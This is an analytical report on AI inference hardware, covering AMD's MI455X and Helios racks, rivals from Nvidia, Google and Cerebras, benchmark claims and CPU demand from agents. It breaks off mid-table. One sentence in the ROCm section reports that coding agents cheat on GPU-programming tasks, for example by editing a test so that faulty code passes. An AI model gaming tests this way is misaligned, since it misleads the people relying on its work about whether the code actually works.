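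Higher numerical precision makes training slower and more expensive. In a common 8-bit format, the next number after 1 is 1.125, so adding a correction of 0.001 to a parameter of 1 changes nothing. Developers therefore keep the parameters in a more precise format, even if they do some multiplications at 8 bits. According to AMD, the MI455X peaks at 5 petaflops with 16-bit numbers, a quarter of its 8-bit speed and an eighth of its 4-bit speed. The gap between training and inference may narrow, since AMD has added features meant to make 4-bit training practical, and Google's training chip also supports 4-bit arithmetic.

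Nobody waits for each token during a training run that lasts weeks, so a developer can choose the batch size that gives the most work per dollar. But customers using a chatbot or a coding agent expect a reply within seconds. Reinforcement learning combines the two, because generating rollouts is decode but no customer is waiting for them. Microsoft plans to use its Maia 200 inference chip for reinforcement learning and synthetic data (Microsoft, *Maia 200*). Sales of inference chips are therefore an unreliable measure of how much computing serves customers.

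### Running the two phases on different hardware

Prefill and decode also slow each other down when they share a chip. If an MI455X is serving 100 requests at 10 milliseconds a step and a new 10,000-token prompt arrives, prefilling that prompt takes at least 70 milliseconds. Each of the other 100 users would have received about seven tokens in that time. The software can process the prompt in smaller pieces to avoid one long pause, but the chip still has to do the prefill work.

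Disaggregated inference avoids this by running prefill on one group of chips and decode on another. The prefill group builds the KV cache and sends it over the network to the decode group, which produces the answer. For a 10,000-token prompt, the 1.6 GB cache takes about 16 milliseconds to cross an 800-gigabit link, a short time compared with the prefill itself. Operators can then choose different hardware for each phase. *LaMoSys3.5D* (2025) describes earlier research that split the work between Nvidia's H100 and older A100 GPUs, and other systems that used separate groups of identical chips.

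Deciding how many chips to put in each group is difficult because the best split depends on the length of the answers. At 40% of peak speed, prefill for 10,000 tokens takes 175 milliseconds of chip time. In a batch of 100, a 500-token answer adds 50 milliseconds of decode and a 5,000-token answer adds 500 milliseconds. An operator with 100 chips should therefore use 78 for prefill if answers are short, but only 26 if they are long. If the operator splits them for long answers and customers ask for short ones, the system handles only a third as many requests as it could with the right split.

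An operator can move general-purpose GPUs between the prefill and decode groups, but this is harder if each group uses chips that are good at only one phase. IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *AWS to deploy AI inference chips from Cerebras in its data centers* therefore recommends disaggregation for large, stable workloads, and the traditional combined approach for customers whose mix of prefill and decode varies. Agents fall somewhere in between, because a large provider of coding agents may have steady traffic overall, but each agent switches between prefill and decode every time a tool returns a result.

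### Chips with faster memory for decode

The most radical decode chips keep data in SRAM, memory on the processor itself. SRAM is extremely fast but so bulky that a chip can hold very little of it. Nvidia acquired this technology through a $20 billion deal with the chip company Groq, licensing its designs and hiring its founder, Jonathan Ross. The first product, the Groq 3 LPU, appeared three months later, in March 2026, according to Techzine's *Nvidia’s Groq 3 LPU targets agentic AI inference at GTC 2026* (2026).

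Each LPU has 500 MB of SRAM with a bandwidth of 150 TB/s, according to Nvidia, and a rack called the LPX holds 256 of them. Together they have 128 GB of memory, less than a third of what one MI455X has, but about 1,650 times its bandwidth. The rack could hold the 70-billion-parameter model in 8-bit numbers, with room left for the caches of seven agents at 48,000 tokens each. A trillion-parameter model would need eight of these racks, but only three MI455Xs. This is why SemiAnalysis considers LPUs on their own uneconomical for serving tokens at scale, though their speed can command a high price.

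Nvidia combines LPUs with its Rubin GPUs. The GPUs process the context, while the LPUs speed up decode, and both help calculate every layer. Nvidia says the LPX produced 3,400 tokens a second in a benchmark with the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model and a context of 100,000 tokens, four times as fast as the nearest alternative. A single MI455X could produce at most about 750 tokens a second with that model at 8 bits, even without a cache, so a GPU maker would need several linked chips or speculative decoding to compete on speed. The LPX went into full production in August 2026, and the cloud company Nebius was the first to adopt it.

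Amazon is taking a similar approach with Cerebras, which makes each processor from a whole silicon wafer. Amazon (2026) announced in March that its Trainium chips would handle prefill and Cerebras's CS-3 systems would handle decode. The wafer has a bandwidth of 21,000 TB/s but only 44 GB of SRAM, so even the 70-billion-parameter model would not fit on one wafer at 8 bits per parameter. AMD has also arranged to combine its GPUs with Cerebras systems, according to *AMD率先发布2纳米芯片，挑战英伟达机架霸权* (郑, 2026).

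These partnerships reflect a memory limit that both Groq and Cerebras reached. Ma and Patterson note that keeping everything in SRAM seemed plausible when the companies started about a decade ago, but language models soon outgrew SRAM, and both companies had to add external memory. Growing KV caches make it even harder to do without a GPU's larger memory.

### Inference chips with conventional memory

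Google and Microsoft have made less drastic changes. Their inference chips still rely on HBM, but have more SRAM or a different balance of arithmetic and bandwidth. Google announced separate chips for training and inference, the TPU 8t and TPU 8i, in April 2026. It wanted separate designs partly because mixture-of-experts models create much more network traffic, according to ServeTheHome (2026). The table compares the two TPUs with Microsoft's Maia 200, released in January 2026, and with the MI455X. The crossover is higher than in the earlier example because the table's speeds are for 4-bit numbers.

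| Chip | Main use | Peak speed at 4 bits | HBM | Memory bandwidth | Crossover (operations per byte) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU 8t | Pre-training | 12.6 petaflops | 216 GB | 6.5 TB/s | 1,930 |
| TPU 8i | Inference, reinforcement learning | 10.1 petaflops | 288 GB | 8.6 TB/s | 1,170 |
| Maia 200 | Inference | Over 10 petaflops | 216 GB | 7 TB/s | About 1,430 |
| MI455X | Training and inference | 40.3 petaflops | 432 GB | 23.3 TB/s | 1,730 |

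A low crossover suits decode, because the chip can use more of its arithmetic capacity at a given batch size. The MI455X's crossover is closer to that of Google's training chip than to that of Google's inference chip. Buyers who use the MI455X only for decode therefore pay for a lot of arithmetic capacity that they can't use. But it has 2.7 times the memory bandwidth of a TPU 8i, and without comparable prices the table can't show which chip produces tokens more cheaply.

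The two Google chips are fairly similar. The TPU 8i is 20% slower at arithmetic than the TPU 8t but has 32% more memory bandwidth and three times the SRAM. Vahdat, Google's chief technologist for AI infrastructure, says both can run either kind of work, but that specialisation makes them more efficient. Google has since added a TPU 8i Max with twice the arithmetic speed, SRAM and memory bandwidth of the 8i. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* still listed all the eighth-generation chips as "coming soon" in November 2026. Microsoft already uses the Maia 200 in a data centre in Iowa and says it delivers 30% more performance per dollar than the company's previous best hardware.

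### What this means for general-purpose GPUs

Specialised chips have not displaced GPUs so far. Patel and Singh put GPUs at roughly 80% of AI accelerator revenue and expect them to remain the default for training and varied workloads. They think custom chips do best where one company runs a large volume of stable work. Google and Microsoft fit that description because they can design chips around their own models and keep them busy. A cloud company renting accelerators to thousands of customers, however, has to prepare for work it can't predict. Start-ups such as Etched and d-Matrix, which also design chips for language models, have to find customers whose needs are as predictable as Google's and Microsoft's.

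Designing a chip for one phase is also risky because models change faster than hardware. In September 2025 Nvidia announced a prefill GPU, the Rubin CPX, with 30 petaflops of 4-bit compute and 128 GB of GDDR7, which is cheaper than HBM but has much less bandwidth, according to Tom's Hardware. By March 2026 the CPX had disappeared from Nvidia's presentations, and the Groq chips seemed to have taken its place, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia removes Rubin CPX accelerators from its roadmap* (2026). Schilling now reports in *Mit HBM4 anstatt GDDR7* that the CPX will arrive in early 2027 with HBM4, the newest HBM, instead of GDDR7.

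Faster memory would make the CPX better suited to sparse models and long contexts, but also more like an ordinary GPU. *SPAD* found a similar problem with its proposed prefill chip, whose advantage shrank as prompts got longer and eventually became a disadvantage. Agents produce these long prompts, so the spread of agents strengthens the case for special decode chips but weakens the case for prefill chips with cheap memory. GPU makers such as AMD are therefore more likely to lose work in fast decode, where customers will pay for speed, than in prefill.

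## How well do AMD's accelerators and Helios racks fit inference?

The specifications of AMD's newest accelerator, the MI455X, suit inference well. It has 50% more memory than Nvidia's competing Rubin GPU and slightly more memory bandwidth. But the figures that put it ahead of Rubin come from AMD's own models and laboratory. In an outside test, AMD's older MI355X produced a third to a half fewer tokens than a GPU in Nvidia's GB200 rack. Five large customers were running the first Helios racks by early November 2026, although AMD has not disclosed how many it has shipped.

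### The product range

AMD sells its data centre accelerators under the name Instinct. The table lists the current models, with specifications from AMD, StorageReview and Peddie's *AMD widens MI400 family for Helios* (2026).

| Model | Memory | Intended use |
|---|---|---|
| MI350P | 144 GB | A card for ordinary air-cooled servers |
| MI355X | 288 GB | Servers with eight linked GPUs |
| MI450X | 288 GB | Helios racks, for models that need less memory |
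| MI455X | 432 GB | Helios racks, for the largest models and longest contexts |
| MI430X | 432 GB | Scientific computing, from 2027 |

The MI350P is for companies that want to run AI in an existing data centre. AMD says one card can hold a model with 260 billion parameters at 4 bits each. Such a model takes up 130 GB, which leaves only 14 GB for KV caches, so serving many users would take several cards. AMD also claims 5.1 times the output of Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000 with the Llama 3.3 70B model, or up to 4.2 times per dollar. It tested nine loads, from one request at a time to 512, and chose the one where its lead was largest. The price comparison uses AMD's own estimate for an MI350P server ($327,000) and a list price for the Nvidia server ($266,000).

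A Helios rack has 72 MI455Xs with 31 TB of HBM in total. AMD's product page describes Helios as "a reference design, not a product for sale". Partners such as HPE, Lenovo and Supermicro build and sell the racks, so customers depend on both AMD and these partners for delivery.

### What the extra memory buys

If KV caches fill all the memory that the model leaves free, each decode step reads the whole memory, and

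tokens per second = (bandwidth / cache per request) × (1 − model size / memory size)

Output therefore rises in proportion to bandwidth. Extra memory raises output only by reducing the share of each step spent reading the model. The table applies the formula to the earlier example of a 70-billion-parameter model with an 8-bit cache and 10,000-token contexts. The bandwidths are peak figures from Peddie and from xpu.pub's *Ain’t Too Proud*, a technical review of the MI455X.

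| GPU | Memory | Bandwidth | Requests at once | Tokens a second in total | Tokens a second per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI355X | 288 GB | 8 TB/s | 133 | 3,700 | 28 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 288 GB | 22 TB/s | 133 | 10,200 | 76 |
| MI450X | 288 GB | 23.3 TB/s | 133 | 10,800 | 81 |
| MI455X | 432 GB | 23.3 TB/s | 220 | 11,900 | 54 |

The MI455X can serve 65% more requests at once than the MI450X, but it produces only 11% more tokens because each user gets them more slowly. In a full rack, the MI455X's extra 144 GB of memory per GPU raises output by less than 1%. A trillion-parameter model at 4 bits, spread over 72 GPUs, takes up about 7 GB on each, which leaves nearly all the memory free on either GPU.

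The extra memory is more useful for agents, because it can hold the caches of agents that are waiting for a tool. Shan, Nishball and Xie (2026), in *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?*, a SemiAnalysis review of AMD's hardware and software, describe about three months of the firm's own coding-agent traffic. The median model call had 140,000 input tokens and 396 output tokens. With unlimited storage, 99.2% of the input would already be in a cache, leaving about 1,100 new tokens to process. A GPU that has discarded the cache has to process all 140,000, or 125 times as many.

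In earlier roadmaps, AMD planned to give each MI455X up to 1 TB of cheaper memory in addition to its HBM, enough to hold more than twice as many waiting caches as the HBM itself. The finished product lacks it, and Shan and colleagues blame the memory shortage.

Other features help inference and training alike. The MI355X links eight GPUs directly, while Helios links 72 through a single layer of switches, according to *AMD's Instinct MI455X* (Cozma, Nockert and Nintonito, 2026). The larger group helps sparse models most during inference, because their experts can be spread across many GPUs, but developers also split models across GPUs to train them. New circuits in the MI455X move data between HBM and the compute units while calculations continue, which helps with both. AMD also gave the MI455X very little of the 64-bit arithmetic that scientific simulations need, and put it instead in the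 MI430X, which has less than a quarter of the MI455X's 4-bit speed.

AMD (2026) markets Helios for large-scale inference, training and fine-tuning. That description fits a general-purpose system with an unusual amount of memory.

### AMD's comparison with Vera Rubin

The table compares Helios with Nvidia's newest rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, which also has 72 GPUs. The first two columns of figures come from AMD's July slides.

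| Specification of the whole rack | Helios | Lead over Vera Rubin | What it mainly helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit speed | 2.9 exaflops | 15% | Prefill |
| 8-bit speed | 1.4 exaflops | 15% | Prefill and training |
| HBM capacity | 31 TB | 50% | Long contexts, waiting agents |
| HBM bandwidth | 1,700 TB/s | 6% | Decode |
| Bandwidth between GPUs in the rack | 260 TB/s | None | Sparse models |
| Bandwidth to other racks | 43 TB/s | 50% | Training |

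AMD's MI455X has only 6% more memory bandwidth than Nvidia's Rubin, and bandwidth matters most for decode. The MI455X has twelve stacks of HBM and Rubin has eight, but Nvidia runs each stack about 40% faster. Shan and colleagues say that Nvidia raised its target speed to close the gap with the MI455X, and that memory suppliers struggled to meet it, which delayed Rubin. AMD could have the same problem with the MI450X, which it announced on 12 November. That GPU gets 23.3 TB/s from eight stacks, so each stack has to run 50% faster than in the MI455X and slightly faster than in Rubin.

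Rubin may also need less bandwidth. It can calculate with parameters compressed to 3 bits, which the MI455X can't do, according to Shan and colleagues. Reading 3-bit parameters instead of 4-bit ones moves a quarter less data, which more than offsets AMD's 6% bandwidth lead if the model stays accurate enough. However, compressing the parameters would not shrink the KV caches, which make up most of what a GPU reads when it serves many agents.

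Helios has a 50% lead over Vera Rubin in bandwidth between racks only if each GPU has three network cards. That many are needed to reach AMD's figure of 43 TB/s, which is 2.4 terabits a second in each direction per GPU. Shan and colleagues expect most customers to install two, which would reduce Helios's bandwidth to about 29 TB/s, the same as Vera Rubin's.

AMD's lead in 4-bit speed also depends on which Nvidia figure AMD uses. The slides imply 35 petaflops for each Rubin GPU, compared with 40 for the MI455X, but xpu.pub lists Rubin at 50. According to an endnote, AMD used Nvidia's "dense" figure, which normally excludes any speedup from skipping zeros in the model. The higher figure presumably includes a speedup of that kind. The choice of figure affects the comparison for prefill but hardly at all for decode.

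AMD says these specifications give Helios 10–15% more tokens per GPU than Vera Rubin at three different speeds per user. The comparison uses Kimi K2 Thinking, a large sparse model, with 32,000 input tokens and 8,000 output tokens. According to an endnote, AMD modelled the Helios figures and compared them with Nvidia's published figures, which were also modelled.

The claim of up to 30% more tokens per dollar is weaker still, because it adds a forecast of hourly prices to the modelled output. If Helios produces 10–15% more tokens, its GPUs must cost 12–15% less per hour than Nvidia's to give a 30% advantage per dollar (1.15 / 1.3 = 0.88 and 1.10 / 1.3 = 0.85). At equal prices, the advantage would be 10–15%, and a price cut by Nvidia could remove it.

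AMD also says that the MI455X produces up to 34 times as many tokens as the MI355X, at as little as one-eighteenth of the cost per token. These figures, based on measurements with the DeepSeek V4 Flash model, apply when each user receives tokens very quickly. When the operator maximizes total tokens instead, the gain is fourfold, much closer to the 2.9-fold increase in bandwidth. At high speeds per user, a group of eight MI355Xs produces so few tokens that almost any rack-scale system would look many times better. If the two maximums come from the same test, AMD assumed that an hour on an MI455X costs nearly twice as much as an hour on an MI355X (34 / 18 = 1.9).

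### What benchmarks show

MLPerf, run by the industry group MLCommons, is the best-known set of AI hardware tests. Companies run the tests on their own equipment under common rules. Principled Technologies describes three versions: "offline" measures maximum output with no limit on delay, "server" imitates live traffic such as a chatbot's, and "interactive" sets stricter limits on delay. HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) summarizes the September round. SemiAnalysis runs its own benchmark, InferenceX, and its *DeepSeek R1 — GB200 NVL72 vs MI355X* gives results as of May 2026. The table also includes a test AMD ran in October, which Peddie reports.

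| Source | Workload and setting | AMD hardware | Nvidia hardware | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | DeepSeek-R1, 93 tokens a second per user | MI355X | GB200 NVL72 | AMD 7,706 tokens a second per GPU, Nvidia 11,532 |
| SemiAnalysis | DeepSeek-R1, 162 tokens a second per user | MI355X | GB200 NVL72 | AMD 2,021 tokens a second per GPU, Nvidia 4,192 |
| HardverFokusz.hu | DeepSeek-R1, offline and server | 512 MI355Xs | 288 GB300 or GB200 GPUs | AMD first |
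| HardverFokusz.hu | GPT-OSS 120B | MI355X | GB300, groups of 8 and 72 | Nvidia first |
| HardverFokusz.hu | Llama 2 70B | MI355X | GB200 | AMD faster |
| Peddie, from AMD | DeepSeek-R1, offline | MI455X | Vera Rubin NVL72 | AMD 21,333 tokens a second per GPU, up to 30% more than Nvidia |

AMD placed first on DeepSeek-R1 with a cluster that had 78% more GPUs than Nvidia's largest, so the result is weak evidence of how good its chips are. AMD would have won on total output even if each MI355X had produced only 57% as much as each Nvidia GPU. The result does show that AMD's software can keep 512 GPUs working on one benchmark.

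SemiAnalysis's test is more informative because it compares the chips at the same speed per user and also estimates cost. At 93 tokens a second per user, a million tokens cost $0.054 on the MI355X and $0.045 on the GB200. At 162 tokens a second, they cost $0.21 on the MI355X and $0.12 on the GB200. These prices imply about $1.50 for an hour on an MI355X and $1.85 on a GB200. AMD's hardware is a fifth cheaper to run, but its lower output makes each token more expensive. An hour on an MI355X would have to cost about 90 cents to match Nvidia's cost per token at the higher speed.

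The GB200 rack links 72 GPUs, while an MI355X server links only eight, which probably explains why the gap widens at higher speeds. Helios removes this difference, so the MI355X's results may understate how well AMD will do with the MI455X, particularly for agents and other uses where customers pay for speed.

In *The Many Aspects of Inference Performance*, AMD objects that a similar comparison by Nvidia used 4-bit numbers and had the model predict three extra tokens at a time, a form of speculative decoding. AMD says that with 8-bit numbers and no extra predictions on either side, the MI355X costs materially less per token than Nvidia's GB300 rack when it serves many users at over 60 tokens a second each. The objection is fair for the many customers who run models at 8 bits. But a customer choosing hardware wants to know what each system can do with its best settings, and switching off speculative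 decoding hides an advantage that Nvidia's customers can use.

AMD's October test is the only measured comparison of the MI455X with Rubin. AMD's claim implies about 16,400 tokens a second for each Rubin GPU, which looks right. In the previous MLPerf round, Nvidia got 2.49 million tokens a second from 288 GB300 GPUs, according to The Decoder, or about 8,650 each. HardverFokusz.hu reports that Vera Rubin was 95% faster than the GB300 in September, which would put Rubin at about 16,900 per GPU.

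AMD's result is harder to check because AMD ran the test in its own laboratory and did not submit it to MLPerf. AMD also had a month longer than Nvidia to tune its software. Nvidia had made some of its results up to 1.6 times faster between the two most recent MLPerf rounds through software alone, so a 30% lead could disappear in one round. The offline setting also puts no limit on response time, so the result applies better to generating synthetic data or processing documents overnight than to a coding agent with a programmer waiting for it.

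A newer MLPerf test, MLPerf Endpoints, is closer to the work Su was describing. It simulates agents, whose conversations grow as they generate reasoning, tool calls and responses, according to NVIDIA (2026). *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*, written for Nvidia by Koparkar (2026), reports that Vera Rubin did more than ten times as much agentic work per watt as Nvidia's previous generation in the first results, published on 16 November. The result does not show how Vera Rubin compares with Helios, but it sets a standard AMD will have to meet.

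Nvidia's position looks stronger in training. It won every test in the MLPerf Training round published the same day and was the only company with results in all of them, so AMD had results in only some of the tests at most. Schilling (2026), in *MLPerf Training v6.1*, reports that Nvidia used up to 10,240 GPUs and that Google was the company that kept pace with it. AMD may therefore gain more than Nvidia from a shift to inference, where AMD's hardware has come closest to Nvidia's in public tests.

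### ROCm and the software gap

ROCm is the software that lets AI programs run on AMD's GPUs. Its rival is Nvidia's CUDA, which most AI developers learned first and has long been the main reason to buy Nvidia's hardware. Shan and colleagues write that SemiAnalysis once gave AMD no chance of catching up in accelerators, largely because of its software, but now gives it a "great chance" if AMD fixes the slow production of Helios and the shortage of GPUs for its own programmers.

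AMD's software has improved quickly. In AMD's own tests, newer software made inference 3.3 times faster on average, but training only 2.4 times faster. AMD (2026) says it made DeepSeek V4 run over 100 times faster on the MI355X within a month of the model's release. A gain that large means the first version was nearly unusable. Customers who want to serve a new model in its first week are therefore safer with Nvidia, while those who run the same model for months lose less by choosing AMD.

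In July, the gap was widest for models spread across many GPUs, which is how the largest developers serve theirs. DeepSeek-R1 has 256 routed experts. Spreading them over 64 GPUs instead of eight reduces the number on each GPU from 32 to four, which frees memory for KV caches and lets each expert process more tokens at once. Nvidia reports that this technique, called wide expert parallelism, gives up to 2.28 times as much output per GPU with a related DeepSeek model. Shan and colleagues found that none of AMD's software for the MI455X supported it yet. Without it, a customer running sparse models gets little benefit from 72 linked GPUs.

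Running prefill and decode on separate groups of AMD GPUs was also unreliable. On the MI355X, this setup was often slower than a single eight-GPU server or only slightly faster, although it produced two to three times as much output on DeepSeek-R1.

One fault lowered DeepSeek-R1's score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, from the usual 94% to about 80% when the model served 64 requests at once in a particular configuration. An earlier version, which AMD fixed in June, produced fluent but wrong answers that scored zero. AMD attributed the remaining errors to rare numerical problems and declined to prioritize them. A benchmark that measures only speed would miss this kind of fault.

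According to xpu.pub, AMD's new MI455X runs threads in groups of 32, as Nvidia's GPUs do, whereas the MI355X used groups of 64. This and other similarities should make programs written for Nvidia's GPUs easier to adapt. However, the MI455X uses a different instruction set from the MI355X, so AMD has to rewrite many of its most carefully tuned routines and test them on both chips.

AMD hopes that AI agents will do much of the rewriting. Its ROCm.ai tools, due in August, teach coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex to write and tune programs for its GPUs. Shan and colleagues describe one verified gain of about 22% from an agent's work. They also found that agents cheat on such tasks, for example by editing a test so that faulty code passes, and that AMD has had to build safeguards. Every agent also needs GPUs to test its code. Even with the thousands more GPUs on the way, AMD's programmers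 would have less than a tenth of the capacity Nvidia's have.

These findings date from July, and AMD's October result suggests that its software has improved since. But DeepSeek-R1 is nearly two years old and everyone tunes for it, so good results with it may not carry over to new models.

### The joint system with Cerebras

For customers who want the fastest possible decode, AMD offers Helios together with Cerebras's wafer-sized chips. In its slides, AMD presents Helios as the high-throughput part and Cerebras as the low-latency part. This suggests that Helios handles prefill and Cerebras handles decode, as it does in Amazon's system, though AMD doesn't say so explicitly. Shan and colleagues also describe the arrangement as splitting prefill from decode, and compare it to Nvidia's deal with Groq.

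AMD and Cerebras claim that combining Helios with Cerebras chips produces up to five times as many tokens per second per kilowatt as Cerebras chips alone, when running Kimi K2.6 at a similar speed for each user. The figure comes from modeling the companies did together. It doesn't compare the joint system with Helios alone or with any Nvidia product, so it supports adding Helios to Cerebras chips but doesn't show that the combination beats Nvidia's Rubin GPUs with Groq chips.

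A simple calculation shows what the claim requires. Suppose Cerebras chips alone use energy P for prefill and D for decode on each request, and Helios does the same prefill with energy H. Then

gain = (P + D) / (H + D)

Even if Helios used no energy, a fivefold gain would require D to be at most a fifth of P + D, so prefill must take at least four fifths of the energy when Cerebras works alone. That is plausible for agents, which read far more than they write, but not for long reasoning from a short question. The requirement would be less strict if moving prefill off the Cerebras chips also let them decode more requests at once.

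The joint system also needs a lot of hardware. At 4 bits each, Kimi K2.6's trillion parameters would take up at least twelve 44 GB wafers, not counting KV caches. The system makes sense mainly for a provider with enough customers who will pay extra for speed. AMD said in July that the system would be available in the second half of 2026, starting in Cerebras's own cloud.

### What customers run on AMD hardware

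AMD says its partners use its systems for both training and inference. None of the five largest partners has published its split between the two, but AMD's announcements and SemiAnalysis's reporting give some indication.

| Customer | Reported use | Training or inference |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Running Claude's inference software on AMD GPUs | Inference |
| Meta | Mostly a special MI455 for recommendation systems | Probably both |
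| OpenAI | Optimising "GPT-class workloads" for the MI455X | Not stated |
| Microsoft | Helios racks in its Azure cloud, probably mainly for OpenAI | Not stated |
| Oracle | First Helios racks in operation | Not stated |

Anthropic provides the clearest example of inference on AMD hardware. Shan and colleagues report that Anthropic's head of compute, Tom Brown, described using Claude over a weekend to get the company's internal inference software running on AMD's chips. If a large developer can move its models to those chips in days, CUDA is much less of an obstacle than it used to be. However, making the software run efficiently takes much more work, and Anthropic and AMD have agreed to work on that for several years.

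Meta's orders are less encouraging for AMD because most are for chips without its main advantage for inference, a large memory. Shan and colleagues report that Meta, one of AMD's biggest customers, has mostly ordered a version of the MI455 with half the computing silicon and half the HBM stacks of the MI455X. Each stack also holds only two thirds as much, which works out at 144 GB in total, a third of the MI455X's memory. This version suits systems that recommend posts and advertisements, which need more CPU power for each GPU. Meta's language model researchers prefer Rubin, according to the review.

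Microsoft skipped two generations of AMD accelerators after the MI300X in 2023 because of unreliable memory and poor software. Its return suggests that AMD has fixed enough of these problems to compete again. Shan and colleagues believe that OpenAI will be the main user of Microsoft's Helios racks. If they are right, demand from Microsoft and OpenAI partly overlaps, and AMD's customer base is less diverse than it looks.

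### The Helios ramp

AMD said on 23 July that Helios was in full production and would ship by the end of the third quarter, The Straits Times reported. Two days later, Shan and colleagues described serious production problems. Each rack has 1,728 cables connecting its switches to the rest of the rack, and any of them can fail during assembly. Nvidia had similar trouble with its GB200 racks and removed such cables from the trays in Vera Rubin, but too late for AMD to do the same. Up to 85% of the links between GPUs and switches also need extra chips to boost the signal. Each rack has more than 550 of these chips, and technicians have to tune them all.

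AMD appears to have met its date, at least for the GPUs. On its earnings call in early November, Su said volume shipments of the MI455X had begun in the third quarter, which ended in September. The first Helios racks were running models and other workloads for Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle, according to *AMD苏姿丰：预计Helios机柜的交付将在四季度放量* (杨, 2026), a Chinese report of the call. *AMD expands server CPU ambitions* (Hsiao, 2026) also reports the first Helios shipments that brought in revenue.

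Su expected deployments to increase significantly in the fourth quarter as Lenovo, HPE, Dell and Supermicro began to deliver racks. Supermicro started in early November, according to Peddie. The first racks at five customers could number between a handful and several hundred, and AMD does not publish how many GPUs it sells or their average price. Its data centre revenue combines GPUs with server CPUs, so GPU sales cannot be worked out from that figure.

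A slow start would be costly because AMD now plans a new rack every year. The next one, Helios 500, is due in 2027, and Shan and colleagues expect it to link 256 GPUs across three racks. If the current design doesn't reach full volume until mid-2027, some customers may prefer to wait for Helios 500.

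## Why do agents need CPUs, and what is AMD's Helion rack?

Agents need CPUs because most of the tools they call, such as compilers, databases and test suites, run on CPUs. In published measurements, tools take from about 12% to nearly 90% of an agent's time on a task. Su's 60% figure seems to cover only accelerators, not this CPU work. AMD has more than tripled its forecast for server CPU sales in 2030, to over $200 billion, and has designed Helion, a rack with up to 32,768 CPU cores. Buying more CPUs takes some money and power away from accelerators, but the amounts are small compared with the accelerator market.

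### Three jobs for a server CPU

Jean Hu, AMD's finance chief, divided the server CPU market into three parts at a Bank of America conference on 2 June 2026, according to AMD's transcript (2026).

| Job | What the CPU does | Growth AMD expects |
|---|---|---|
| Host processor, or "head node" | Prepares work for the accelerators in its server and moves data to and from them | Fast, as each CPU manages fewer GPUs |
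| Agent server | Runs agents' code and tools | Fastest, to more than half of the market |
| General-purpose server | Runs databases, websites and business software | Steady but slower |

A slow host CPU leaves expensive accelerators idle. For example, the CPU has to turn a prompt into tokens before the GPU can start. *CPU Micro-Architectural Characteristic Sensitivity Study on CPU-Side Agentic Task Latency* (Adiletta, Ji and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that this step can take up to 49% of the wait for the first token when the rest of the prompt is already in a cache. AMD supplies the host CPUs for Helios, but Nvidia uses its own in its NVL racks, so a large part of this market is closed to AMD.

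A coding agent runs commands that a model has written, and a bad command could delete files that another agent on the same server needs. *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (2026) reports that coding agents therefore commonly run each request in a separate container, a sealed-off software environment. Agents that search the web or retrieve documents can share a container.

General-purpose servers benefit indirectly. An agent handling refunds queries the same payment database as a human clerk, and may do so far more often.

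AMD launched its newest server CPU, the EPYC 9006, code-named Venice, in July. According to Converge Digest, it comes in designs with 96, 128 and 256 cores, the parts of a CPU that run instructions. Each core can run two streams of instructions, called threads, so the largest version handles 512 at once. Constellation Research's *AMD makes case for integrated Helios AI stack with new GPUs, CPUs* describes the 256-core line as designed for running agents in isolation.

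### How much of an agent's work runs on CPUs

The 88% figure for CPU processing in *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution* is near the top of a wide range. The paper tested five kinds of agent on two systems, one with an Nvidia workstation GPU and one with a faster H200. It also measured energy on the H200 system, counting only what the chips used above idle.

| Agent | Tools' share of time, workstation GPU | Tools' share of time, H200 | CPU's share of energy, H200 |
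|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions from a large document store | 81–83% | Up to 89% | 61% |
| Chemistry with heavy molecules | 85% | 88% | 35–60% |
| Web search with summaries | 48–55% | 40–45% | 42–57% |
| Coding | 25–38% | Up to 65% | 10–33% |
| Mathematics with an online calculator | About 12% | About 23% | 11–18% |

The coding row matters most for AMD's argument, because programmers have adopted agents faster than other workers. The H200 shortened the model's part of each task but not the tools' part, so the tools' share rose. Faster accelerators should keep raising that share unless CPUs improve as quickly. However, the study used models with at most 32 billion parameters. Larger models take longer to answer, which makes the tools' share smaller. Two of the five researchers work at Intel, which sells CPUs.

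*AgentCgroup* (2026) found that tools played a smaller role in 144 coding-agent tasks. The model took 40–45% of the time, tools took 13–24%, and starting the container and the agent took 31–48%. An operator can avoid much of the start-up delay by keeping containers ready. Excluding start-up, tools took 20–35% of the time.

Time spent on tools also overstates the load on CPUs, because some tools mostly wait for a download or a reply from another server. A few long calls take up most of the tool time. *TraceLab* (2026), a study of coding agents in use, found that the average tool call took 16.8 seconds. For agents running Claude, 70% of calls finished within a second and made up less than 1% of tool time, while the 4.9% that lasted more than a minute made up 92%.

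A single agent can't use many cores. Adiletta and colleagues recorded a model's responses to 39 programming tasks and replayed them on an Intel desktop CPU, so that only the CPU's settings changed between runs. Giving one agent four cores instead of one made the median task up to 5% faster, and eight cores didn't improve on that. Raising the cores' clock speed from 2.5 to 5.5 GHz made the median task 15% faster, or 34% faster with eight agents running at once. AMD's case for CPUs with 256 cores therefore depends on customers running hundreds of agents on each CPU.

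### How many CPUs for each GPU?

In the past, one host CPU served four or eight GPUs. Lisa Su told analysts in the spring that the ratio was moving closer to one to one, and that with enough agents there could be more CPUs than GPUs (Zafar, *AMD’s Lisa Su Pushes Back on GPU Cannibalization Fears*). Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, says the industry expects to go from 16 accelerators per CPU to four and eventually one (Thomas, 2026, *AMD unveils Helion as agentic AI fuels demand for data center CPUs*). Helios has four GPUs per CPU.

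These are mostly expectations. Adiletta and colleagues cite one production system with nearly a million CPU cores and 1,000 GPUs, the equivalent of almost four 256-core CPUs per GPU. But those cores may do a lot of work unrelated to agents.

The measurements of tool time allow a rough estimate. If a GPU handles B model calls at once, and agents spend a share t of their time on tools, then

agents using tools = B × t / (1 − t)

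*Beyond Energy* (2026) gave each agent's container 1.5 threads and 12 GB of memory, based on agents' observed usage. At that rate, a 256-core Venice has room for 341 agents. The table is based on an assumed 100 simultaneous model calls per GPU. The third column is for agents that give up their threads while the model is running, and the last is for agents that keep them for the whole task.

| Share of time on tools | Agents per GPU | GPUs per CPU, threads shared | GPUs per CPU, threads reserved |
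|---|---|---|---|
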